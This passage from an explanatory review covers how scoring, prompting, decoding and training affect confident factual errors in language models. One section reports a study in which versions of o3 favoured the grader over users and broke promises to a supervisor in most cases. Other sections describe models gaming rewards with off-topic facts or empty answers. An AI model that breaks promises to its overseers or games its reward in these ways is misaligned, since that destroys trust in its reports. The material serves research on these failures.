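| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the problem with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

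| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made almost three times as many errors. A penalty of only 0.05 points per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. When the models did answer, o4-mini was right 24% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 46%.

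In 2026 the researchers published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with an experiment on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The scores imply these changes:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
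| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. When the researchers stated a penalty in the question, the check improved every model's score. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

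This experiment shows that the usual scoring discourages a useful change. It doesn't measure how much such scoring contributed during training to the models' habit of guessing. That contribution depends on what developers reward and which versions they release.

The two explanations for confident errors make partly different predictions. If training for approval is the cause, errors should become longer, more formatted or more persuasive, as well as more confident. If scoring is the cause, models should abstain less, but scoring would not particularly encourage headings or padding. Both could operate in the same model. A fair test would train copies of one model on the same questions, each with a different signal (human ratings, right-or-wrong scores, or scores with a penalty for wrong answers), and then compare the polish of their right and wrong answers. The control by Wen and colleagues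 comes close, but its reading task offered no reward for abstaining.

### Models that follow the grader

Besides learning to favor polish, a model might learn a more general tendency to do whatever it believes will score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI.

It is hard to tell whether a model is following the grader's preferences or the user's, because both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set stated that the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. The other set stated the reverse. If each copy then wrote code the way its documents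 said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader and not the user.

They applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, all without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and the company's leaders, changed comparatively little.

The researchers also tested honesty by requiring a model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to complete its task.

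| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in promise-breaking between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it learned from any of the documents, so the documents mainly made it break promises far less often when it believed honesty would score well.

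This makes it more plausible that a model would add polish to please a grader, but the study did not test that. It varied the style of computer code, such as which of two kinds of loop or quotation mark to use. It did not vary the length, layout or confidence of prose, or measure factual errors. The invented documents also described automatic graders that check whether a task is complete, not people comparing two chatbot answers. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released.

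How reward-seeking affects style also depends on what the model believes its grader prefers. A model that believes its grader likes long, assertive answers might write them even when it is unsure, while one that believes its grader penalises unsupported confidence might hedge. Researchers could test this with the same method by teaching one copy of a model that graders prefer assertive answers and users prefer hedged ones, and teaching another copy the reverse. They could then count hedges separately in right and wrong answers. When a reader of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked about using the method to study flattery, one of the researchers replied that it should work for other traits, but that the team had not explored this much.

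## Changing the prompt or the decoding

Users can't change a finished model's training, but they can change its instructions, check or edit its answers, and sometimes change the decoding rule. Any of these can reduce the number of false claims simply by shortening the answers.

### How to judge a fix

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 20 claims each, and 90% of the 2,000 claims are right. The last column shows how well hedges separate false claims from true ones.

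| | Factual precision | Correct claims | Abstentions | AUROC of hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 90% | 1,800 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Answers half as long | 95% | 950 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Model declines half the questions | 95% | 950 | 50 | 0.57 |
| Fewer errors at the same length | 95% | 1,900 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Better-placed hedges | 90% | 1,800 | 0 | 0.75 |

Three of the changes raise factual precision to 95%, but two of those lose 850 correct claims. Judged by precision alone, all three would look equally good and the better hedges would look useless. A fair test of a fix therefore uses the same questions and the same checker before and after, and reports:

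- factual precision
- the number of correct claims per question, including questions the model declined
- the abstention rate, counting empty answers as abstentions
- the diagnostic value of style, such as the AUROC of length and of hedging

The last item matters because a fix can remove the errors that were easiest to spot. If 50 of the 200 false claims had hedges and a filter deleted exactly those, precision would rise to 92%, but the remaining 150 would have no hedge to warn the reader.

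Counting correct claims doesn't show whether the useful ones remain after a fix. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose measuring sufficient correctness, the share of answers that contain enough correct information to answer the question. They also calculate it for only the answers that were sufficient before the fix, to isolate the fix's effect.

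### Asking for shorter answers

The simplest change is to ask for a brief answer. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 17 models, using questions based mostly on satirical news. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. There was no such plan, but one answer named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders.

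The researchers compared neutral instructions with requests to answer briefly or "in a few words". Each model gave about 440 answers under each kind of instruction, and three of the tested models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged all the answers by majority vote. Eleven of the 17 models, including the three judges, did significantly worse when asked to be brief, with drops of up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant difference.

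The score measures how well a model resists a false story, not its factual precision. If a satirical article named yoga as the second leading cause of death in the United States, a model that gave any other cause would pass, even if that cause was also wrong.

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), an article from Giskard, the AI-testing company behind Phare, suggests that brevity reduces accuracy because a good rebuttal needs space to point out the false premise, explain the mistake and give the correct information. The answer "Italy" takes one word, but "No such plan exists" takes only four, so lack of space may not be the whole explanation. A request for a few words may also imply that the question has a simple answer. Adding "unless the question contains a mistake" to the request would help separate the two explanations.

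These results are compatible with the higher factual precision of GPT-4o's shorter biographies. A model can shorten a real person's biography by leaving out obscure films and keeping the birthplace. But when a question has a false premise, the shortest direct answer repeats the error and leaves out the correction.

Shorter answers can also be false more often while containing fewer false claims in total. Suppose a model is asked about a plan that doesn't exist. It accepts the false premise in 30 of 100 long answers, inventing six details each time, and in 50 of 100 short answers, inventing one detail each time. With short answers, the share that resist the premise falls from 70% to 50%, but the number of invented details falls from 180 to 50. The long answers would still be better for someone who wants to know whether the plan exists.

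*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), Giskard's next round of tests, included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor of 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that users stated openly, but no better at noticing a false premise inside a question. The report doesn't compare brief and neutral instructions, so it doesn't show whether asking for brevity still does as much harm. Someone who wants short answers from a current model could ask it to check the premise first and keep only the rest brief.

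### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, leave the prompt alone and delete doubtful claims from the finished answer. The user chooses an error allowance, such as 10%, and the method keeps the any-error rate of the filtered answers within it, on certain assumptions. It works like this:

1. Collect some calibration answers, in which people have marked every claim as true or false.
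2. Give every claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto's best method had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how many of them repeated the claim.
3. Find each calibration answer's safe threshold, the lowest cut-off that removes all its false claims.
4. Sort the safe thresholds and use one of the highest as the cut-off for new answers.
5. Delete every claim in a new answer that doesn't score above the cut-off, and have a model join the rest into prose.

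Here is an invented calibration answer about Marie Curie, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Claim | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She won the physics prize in 1903 | 0.98 | true |
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.95 | true |
| She won the chemistry prize in 1910 | 0.60 | false |
| She taught at the Sorbonne | 0.55 | true |
| She had three daughters | 0.30 | false |

The safe threshold is 0.60, the score of the highest-scoring false claim. Keeping only claims above it removes both false claims, but also the true claim about the Sorbonne. An answer with no false claims has the lowest possible threshold, because no claims need to be removed.

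For $n$ calibration answers and an error allowance of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the safe threshold at rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 answers and a 10% allowance, $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$. If the three largest thresholds are 0.74, 0.82 and 0.93, the 18th smallest is 0.82, so the filter deletes every claim that scores 0.82 or less.

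This works because a new answer has its own, unknown safe threshold. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 19, its threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it is no higher than the cut-off is therefore 18 in 20, or 90%, and in that case the filter removes every false claim.

With a 5% allowance, $k$ is 19, so the cut-off is the largest threshold, 0.93. How much the filter deletes from every future answer then depends on a single calibration answer in which a false claim scored highly. With an allowance below 5%, 19 answers are too few to set a cut-off, and the filter has to delete everything.

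### What the guarantee assumes

The calibration answers have to resemble the new ones, and their labels have to be correct. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the answers differ by setting the cut-off on claims written by GPT-4 and applying it to answers from other models. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they deleted many more true claims. A company that changes its model, or starts getting a different kind of question, should therefore calibrate again.

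The guarantee is also an average over all questions. If three quarters of patients ask about common diseases and the rest ask about rare ones, 90% of all answers can be free of error when the rate is 99% for common diseases but only 63% for rare ones. According to *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), exact guarantees for each individual question are impossible without strong assumptions. The paper instead proposes guarantees for groups of questions, such as those in the same medical area.

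The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. By a standard calculation, a set of 19 answers has about an 8% chance of producing a cut-off so low that fewer than 80% of later answers are free of error. A larger set makes this less likely, but people have to check every claim in it. Mohri and Hashimoto themselves labelled the answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels in earlier research.

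### How much the filter deletes

In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of error before filtering. Raising that share to about 80% required deleting roughly half of the claims. For search-engine questions, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 points, and for mathematics problems, deleting about 10% produced a similar improvement.

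Removing half of an answer's claims can be a serious loss. One original answer listed four people named John Estes, with a note that identifying the right one required more information. The filtered version described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. Its claims about the guitarist may all be true, but a reader looking for the Texas politician wouldn't learn that the name was ambiguous.

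Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied a similar filter to systems that search for documents in up to three rounds before answering. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets. These are the ranges over the six combinations:

| | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no unsupported claim, counting empty answers | 89–91% | 96–97% |
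| Answers with at least one claim left | 32–78% | 10–51% |
| Claims kept | 20–60% | 4–31% |

An empty answer contains no false claim, so it counts as a success. On Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries, GPT-4o-mini had a success rate of 96%, above the 95% target, but fewer than 10% of its answers had any text left. Of the answers that still had text, only 72% were fully supported.

For that model and dataset, raising the target from 80% to 95% lowered the share of surviving claims that were supported, from 87% to 82%. This is probably because the score measured how closely a claim resembled a retrieved document and how closely that document resembled the question, so a sentence with the wrong year could score almost as high as one with the right year. The small calibration sets also caused some of the text loss, because with 30 answers and a 95% target, the formula selects the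 largest threshold.

Deleting claims one at a time can also make an argument incoherent, because later steps may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adds a requirement that the remaining claims make sense together. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) builds the guarantee into how the answer is generated. The method favours whole answers whose claims score well and abstains if necessary. The paper reports that this gives more useful answers than deletion, especially when claims depend on one another.

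### Retrieval and verification

A filter can only remove claims, but retrieval can also increase the number of correct ones. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents, adds the best matches to the prompt and has the model answer from them.

Chen and colleagues compared answers written with and without a reference text and found that more answers were sufficient with the text, for every model size and dataset. On biographies of 198 little-known people, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when all three had the person's Wikipedia page. However, the researchers always supplied the right page, which is equivalent to assuming a perfect search.

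Results with a real search are less impressive. Before filtering, 56% to 76% of the answers in Rehman and Yeh's experiment were fully supported. The rest contained at least one unsupported claim, though not necessarily a false one, since "unsupported" also covered irrelevant and unverifiable statements. The same model wrote and judged the answers.

Verification can catch some of the errors that remain. The system drafts an answer, checks it claim by claim and then corrects or deletes the claims that fail. How much this helps depends on the checker. Take a draft with 45 true claims and 5 false ones, and suppose the system deletes every claim the checker rejects:

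| | True claims left | False claims left | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Catches 80% of false claims, rejects 5% of true ones | 43 | 1 | 98% |
| Catches 40% of false claims, rejects 15% of true ones | 38 | 3 | 93% |

The weaker checker raises precision by three points but deletes about seven correct claims. A system that corrected false claims instead of deleting them would also increase the number of correct ones, but it would have to find the right information as well as detect the mistake.

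Plausible mistakes are hard to detect. Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in answers with false ones that a model rated as claims it might have written itself. The share of filtered answers without errors fell well below the target, because the scores often didn't separate the planted claims from true ones. When they also planted false claims in the calibration answers, the filter met its target again but left many more answers empty.

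In their other tests, giving the checker the reference text helped it keep more true claims. Numerical scores worked better than yes-or-no verdicts, and averaging five scores worked better than using one. Neither asking the checker to reason step by step nor using a larger model reliably helped. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another matched much larger language models.

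A model can also check an answer without documents by answering the question again and abstaining if the two answers disagree, as in the *Nature* experiment by Kalai's team. This discards some right answers and can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Rewriting hedges to match confidence

Another approach leaves the claims alone and changes how certain they sound. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, developed a method that works with several measures of confidence. With the one that worked best, the steps are:

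1. The model answers the same question 20 times, and another model groups the answers by meaning. If the largest group has 14 answers, the estimated confidence is 0.70.
2. A formula corrects this estimate, using earlier questions with known answers.
3. The system looks up phrases that sound about as confident as the corrected estimate. Leading language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, supplied the phrases, and three smaller models rated how sure statements sounded with each one.
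4. A model rewrites one answer from the largest group using those phrases.

The correction in step 2 is

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(w \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $c$ is the original estimate and $c'$ the corrected one. The researchers fitted $w$ and $b$ on 30% of each dataset. If $w = 1$ and $b = -0.85$, an estimate of 0.70 becomes 0.50, and the rewritten answer might say "it could be 1903" instead of "it was 1903".

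They tested five open models on three question datasets. With this measure of confidence, the calibration error of the wording fell by an average of 45% to 59%, depending on the dataset. It fell by 30% to 62% when they fitted the correction on one dataset and used it on another. The method did better than telling the models to hedge when unsure.

Part of this improvement may come from making all of an overconfident model's answers sound less certain, which wouldn't help a reader separate right answers from wrong ones. The list of phrases seems to help with this, because when the researchers gave the rewriting model the corrected confidence but no list, its wording followed that confidence much less closely.

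All of these tests used language models in place of human readers, although the researchers checked the models' ratings against human judgments. People may respond differently. In the live experiment with an AI partner, hedges based on the system's own uncertainty made people slightly more likely to accept unhedged errors.

The answers were also short, and each had one confidence level. A biography with 60 claims would need a separate estimate for each claim, because a single "probably" could cast doubt on a correct birthplace as well as an invented award.

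### Older methods that change the decoding

Some researchers tried to reduce errors by changing how a model picks each token. In nucleus sampling, a common decoding rule, the model draws at random from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$, this group can include unlikely tokens, and choosing one can make an otherwise correct date wrong.

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, suggested that this randomness does more harm late in a sentence. "Samuel Witwer's father is" contains no error yet, but "a Lutheran minister" makes the sentence false. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore reduces $p$ as each sentence goes on:

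$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

Here $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $\lambda$ sets how fast $p$ falls and $\omega$ is its minimum. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the value is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. It returns to 0.9 when a new sentence begins.

One study compared decoding rules on a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters, counting a name, date or other named item as an error if the relevant Wikipedia article didn't mention it.

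| Decoding rule | Named items in error | Variety of wording, from 0 to 1 | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus sampling | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

Factual-nucleus sampling was almost as accurate as greedy decoding, with much less repetition. Factual-nucleus sampling removes errors that come from random choices, but can't supply facts the model lacks. Tests on recent models are hard to find, but some indirect evidence suggests that the possible gain is limited. GPT-4o used greedy decoding in the experiments on biography length, and 9.5% of the claims in its 500-word biographies still failed the check.

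DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", compares predictions from two of the layers through which a language model processes text, an early one and the last. It favours tokens whose probability has risen most between the two, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. At each step it uses the early layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones, and it ignores tokens to which the last layer gives a very low probability.

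Suppose a model is naming the capital of Australia:

| Token | Early layer | Last layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Canberra | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 |

Greedy decoding would pick Sydney. DoLa divides the last probability by the early one and picks Canberra.

Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, tested DoLa on small models up to the Llama 3 generation of 2024, as well as on older ones. In one of their tests, FACTOR, a model has to give the highest probability to the one factually correct continuation out of four. The figures show accuracy without and with DoLa:

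| Model | Wikipedia passages | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3% → 62.1% | 58.2% → 61.7% |
| LLaMA-65B | 72.1% → 70.4% | 62.8% → 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% → 67.4% | 75.6% → 75.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.5% → 61.6% | 68.9% → 69.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52.4% → 40.4% | 67.7% → 46.5% |

The two Llama 3 models gained 3.5 to 5 points on Wikipedia passages and almost nothing on news, while Gemma 2 2B did much worse on both. Sakai and colleagues also tried choosing the early layer based on the model's attention patterns. That helped some of the older models on another test, but made almost no difference for the Llama 3 models and did not prevent Gemma's losses on FACTOR.

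Choosing between ready-made continuations is a different task from writing a 500-word answer, so these scores don't measure how many false claims DoLa would prevent in ordinary use. DoLa took about 24% longer than normal decoding on LLaMA-7B. It also needs predictions from inside the model, and people who use closed models such as Claude through a website can't get these.

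## Changing the training

Lambert describes preference tuning, the stage that includes RLHF, as largely about the style of language and preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers can change the score that training maximises. The smallest change is to stop rewarding length. More ambitious changes add a reward for correct facts or for accurate statements of confidence.

### Taking length out of the reward

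The simplest correction is a length penalty. If the reward model gives an answer of $L$ tokens the score $r$, training maximises $r - \alpha L$ instead. With $\alpha = 0.002$, an answer that is 200 tokens longer than another must score more than 0.4 higher to be preferred. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that a penalty helped but had limits. The relation between reward and length can keep changing as the model's answers change, and a fixed penalty removes only a straight-line relation.

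Another option is to balance the preference data so that the answer raters prefer is no longer usually the longer one. *ODIN* reports that Singhal and colleagues tried this and other changes to the data in 2023, and that the changes either made the reward model less accurate or left a sizeable correlation with length.

ODIN instead trains a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length:

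1. Training fits the sum of the two scores to people's choices.
2. It also pushes the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero, and the correlation between the length score and length towards one.
3. The developer discards the length score and uses only the quality score in reinforcement learning.

The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on about 22,000 human comparisons, starting from Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model:

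| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of reward with length | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with people, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Agreement when people chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Agreement when people chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer one would have matched their choices almost as often as either reward model did. Even ODIN gave the longer answer a higher score in more than half of the pairs where people chose the shorter one.

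Eight students then compared answers of similar length from models trained with each reward, and preferred those from ODIN's models. Their guidelines covered the user's intent, clarity, relevance and brevity, with no separate criterion for factual accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, models scored between 49.7% and 50.0% with every reward. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, ODIN's models scored about 34.6% and the others 33.7% to 33.9%, a gap of six to eight of the test's 817 questions.

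A small example shows why removing length from a reward does not by itself add accuracy. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a relevant answer and 0.002 for each word, but can't tell a right date from a wrong one:

| Answer | Words | Reward | Reward without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 100 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Wrong date | 100 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Right date | 300 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Wrong date | 300 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

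The correction removes the incentive to write 300 words, but right and wrong dates still get the same reward. The model may make fewer false claims because it makes fewer claims overall, but there is no reason to expect its factual precision to rise.

### The length bias in GRPO

Training can also favour long wrong answers when the reward depends only on correctness. This happens in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the reinforcement learning method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It works like this:

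1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each one, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, using the scores in that group.
4. Training makes the tokens of answers with positive advantages more likely and those of answers with negative advantages less likely. It divides each answer's advantage by its number of tokens.

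If two of four answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1:

| Answer | Advantage | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |

Dividing by answer length makes training encourage right answers more strongly when they are short, and discourage wrong answers less strongly, per token, when they are long. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and argued that it partly explains why answers grow during such training, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. Five open-source programs for PPO, an older method, also divided by length, although PPO's published formula doesn't.

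The paper's correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum length allowed. With a constant of 1,000, every token in a wrong answer gets −0.001, however long the answer is. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.33 when one is right and 0.5 when four are right, so dividing by it makes the same difference in score count 1.5 times as much in the first case.

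The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on mathematics problems. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the improvement in reward slowed. With the correction, answers grew less, and wrong answers on five benchmarks became substantially shorter. The model's reasoning accuracy stayed about the same.

Other experiments fit this account. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), training on right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected method to repeat a comparison of the two kinds of training data, and the trends in performance did not change. But *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both Dr. GRPO and DAPO as only partial solutions. DAPO is a correction that weights every token equally across all the answers.

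GRPO's bias towards longer wrong answers and shorter right ones could make length a better predictor of error. It may also contribute to the link between long reasoning traces and mistakes, although *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* found that the link remained after adjusting for this kind of bias. If correcting the bias makes wrong answers as short as right ones, it saves computing time but removes a clue to which answers are wrong.

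### Training on facts the model already knows

To improve accuracy, training has to depend on facts in some way. One way is to train the model on more accurate answers, but this can backfire. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B in several ways on biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183 others. The model wrote some of the training biographies unaided and others with retrieved documents. Retrieval raised its factual precision from 39.1% to 55.4%.

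Some of the training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. After training, the model wrote the test biographies without documents:

| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Imitate its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitate biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
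| Prefer the more factual of its own biographies | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Prefer biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The model trained on the most accurate examples was the least accurate. Lin and colleagues suggest that those examples contained facts that were new to the model, so it learned to write similar details without the information to get them right.

Lin and colleagues argue that standard rewards encourage longer, more detailed answers with more false claims. Their method, FLAME, uses a model's own answers as training examples whenever a request calls for facts. It adds preference pairs in which one of the model's answers is more accurate than the other, and discards pairs that differ too much in helpfulness. With Llama-2-70B, FLAME raised factual precision on biographies by 5.6 points over standard training. A GPT-4 judge found its answers about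 as helpful, preferring them 51.2% of the time.

### Why a reward for general quality is not enough

Training a model to produce answers of higher overall quality does not necessarily make them more accurate. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the overall quality of answers from 0 to 10 and trained Qwen3-8B to get higher ratings. The share of unsupported claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1.

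Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) report similar results in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen 2.5 32B, its non-reasoning counterpart. GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time, although their factual precision was 38%, compared with 51% for Qwen 2.5's. QwQ's answers also contained more correct claims, so the preference may have been reasonable, but training a model on GPT-4o's preferences would do little to encourage precision.

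### Rewarding precision, quantity or both

Developers can instead check the claims in each new answer during reinforcement learning and base the reward on the result. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues made this practical by running many of VeriScore's steps at once, which cut checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds.

The reward still has to balance precision against quantity. Suppose a model can write any of these three answers:

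| Answer | Precision reward | Count reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right claims of 5 | 1.00 | 5 | 1.01 |
| 18 right claims of 20 | 0.90 | 18 | 1.15 |
| 45 right claims of 60 | 0.75 | 45 | 1.12 |

A reward for precision alone favours the shortest answer, and a reward for the number of correct claims favours the longest, despite its 15 errors. The combined reward is part of the formula that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used:

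$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F)$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims, $T$ is the number of all claims and $\lambda$ is the weight on detail, here 0.1. The logarithm makes each additional correct claim worth less than the one before. The balance depends on the weight, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ the longest answer would win again.

A model can score well on precision and quantity with irrelevant claims. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The full reward therefore adds a bonus when a language model rates the answer above one from the original model.

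The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the answers to those from the original model:

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
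| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the least popular answers, because the model added general facts that had little to do with the question. Rewarding relevance as well as precision lowered precision by only 1.6 points and made the answers more popular than the original model's.

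The precision reward didn't make the model write less, although the example above suggests it would. One possible reason is the +1 in the formula, which gives an answer a reward of only 0.5 for one correct claim out of one, but 0.9 for nine out of nine.

In Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a precision-like reward did cut content sharply. This team at Baidu first sampled eight answers to each question from an untuned model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept the important supported ones as a checklist. One part of the reward measured how well a new answer covered the checklist without contradicting it. The other was the average truthfulness of the answer's claims, as estimated by a small model. Here are their results for Qwen2.5-14B on questions based on Wikipedia pages, with recall counted against a target of 32 supported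 claims:

| Reward | Factual precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 55.2% | 68.1% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone raised precision by 29 points but cut recall by almost half. The even mix of facts and truthfulness raised precision by 12 points and slightly improved recall. Its reward also included a length penalty and a general quality score, so length did not depend only on the balance between facts and truthfulness.

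Rewarding a model for the number of claims it makes can have a similar effect. When the same researchers trained a reasoning version of the model to maximise precision, its recall fell from 50.3% to 47.2%. Adding this reward raised recall to 61.6%, but precision fell from 64.7% to 56.8%.

Balancing the training data can have side effects too. Accurate answers are often shorter because they leave out false claims, so a model trained to prefer them may learn to write less. To prevent this, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also ran a version of DPO on pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. The resulting model reached 67.8% precision without reducing the number of supported claims below the original 23.5, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

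All these rewards depend on automatic checkers, so a model may learn the checkers' mistakes as well as the facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used checkers with different underlying models for training and testing, but the same general checking procedure. They note that their study had no human validation.

### One point for an answer without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues proposed a stricter reward, which is 1 if retrieved documents contradict nothing in the answer and 0 if they contradict anything. One false date therefore lowers the reward as much as twenty would. This reward targets the share of answers that contain any error, which rises with the number of claims per answer.

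The reward therefore favours brevity even more than a precision reward does. An answer that admits ignorance also earns the full point, because it contradicts nothing. The main safeguard is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. In one experiment, a penalty strength of 0.001 let the model earn rewards with very short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented this. The right strength may differ between models. The researchers used 0.001 for their 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the smaller one.

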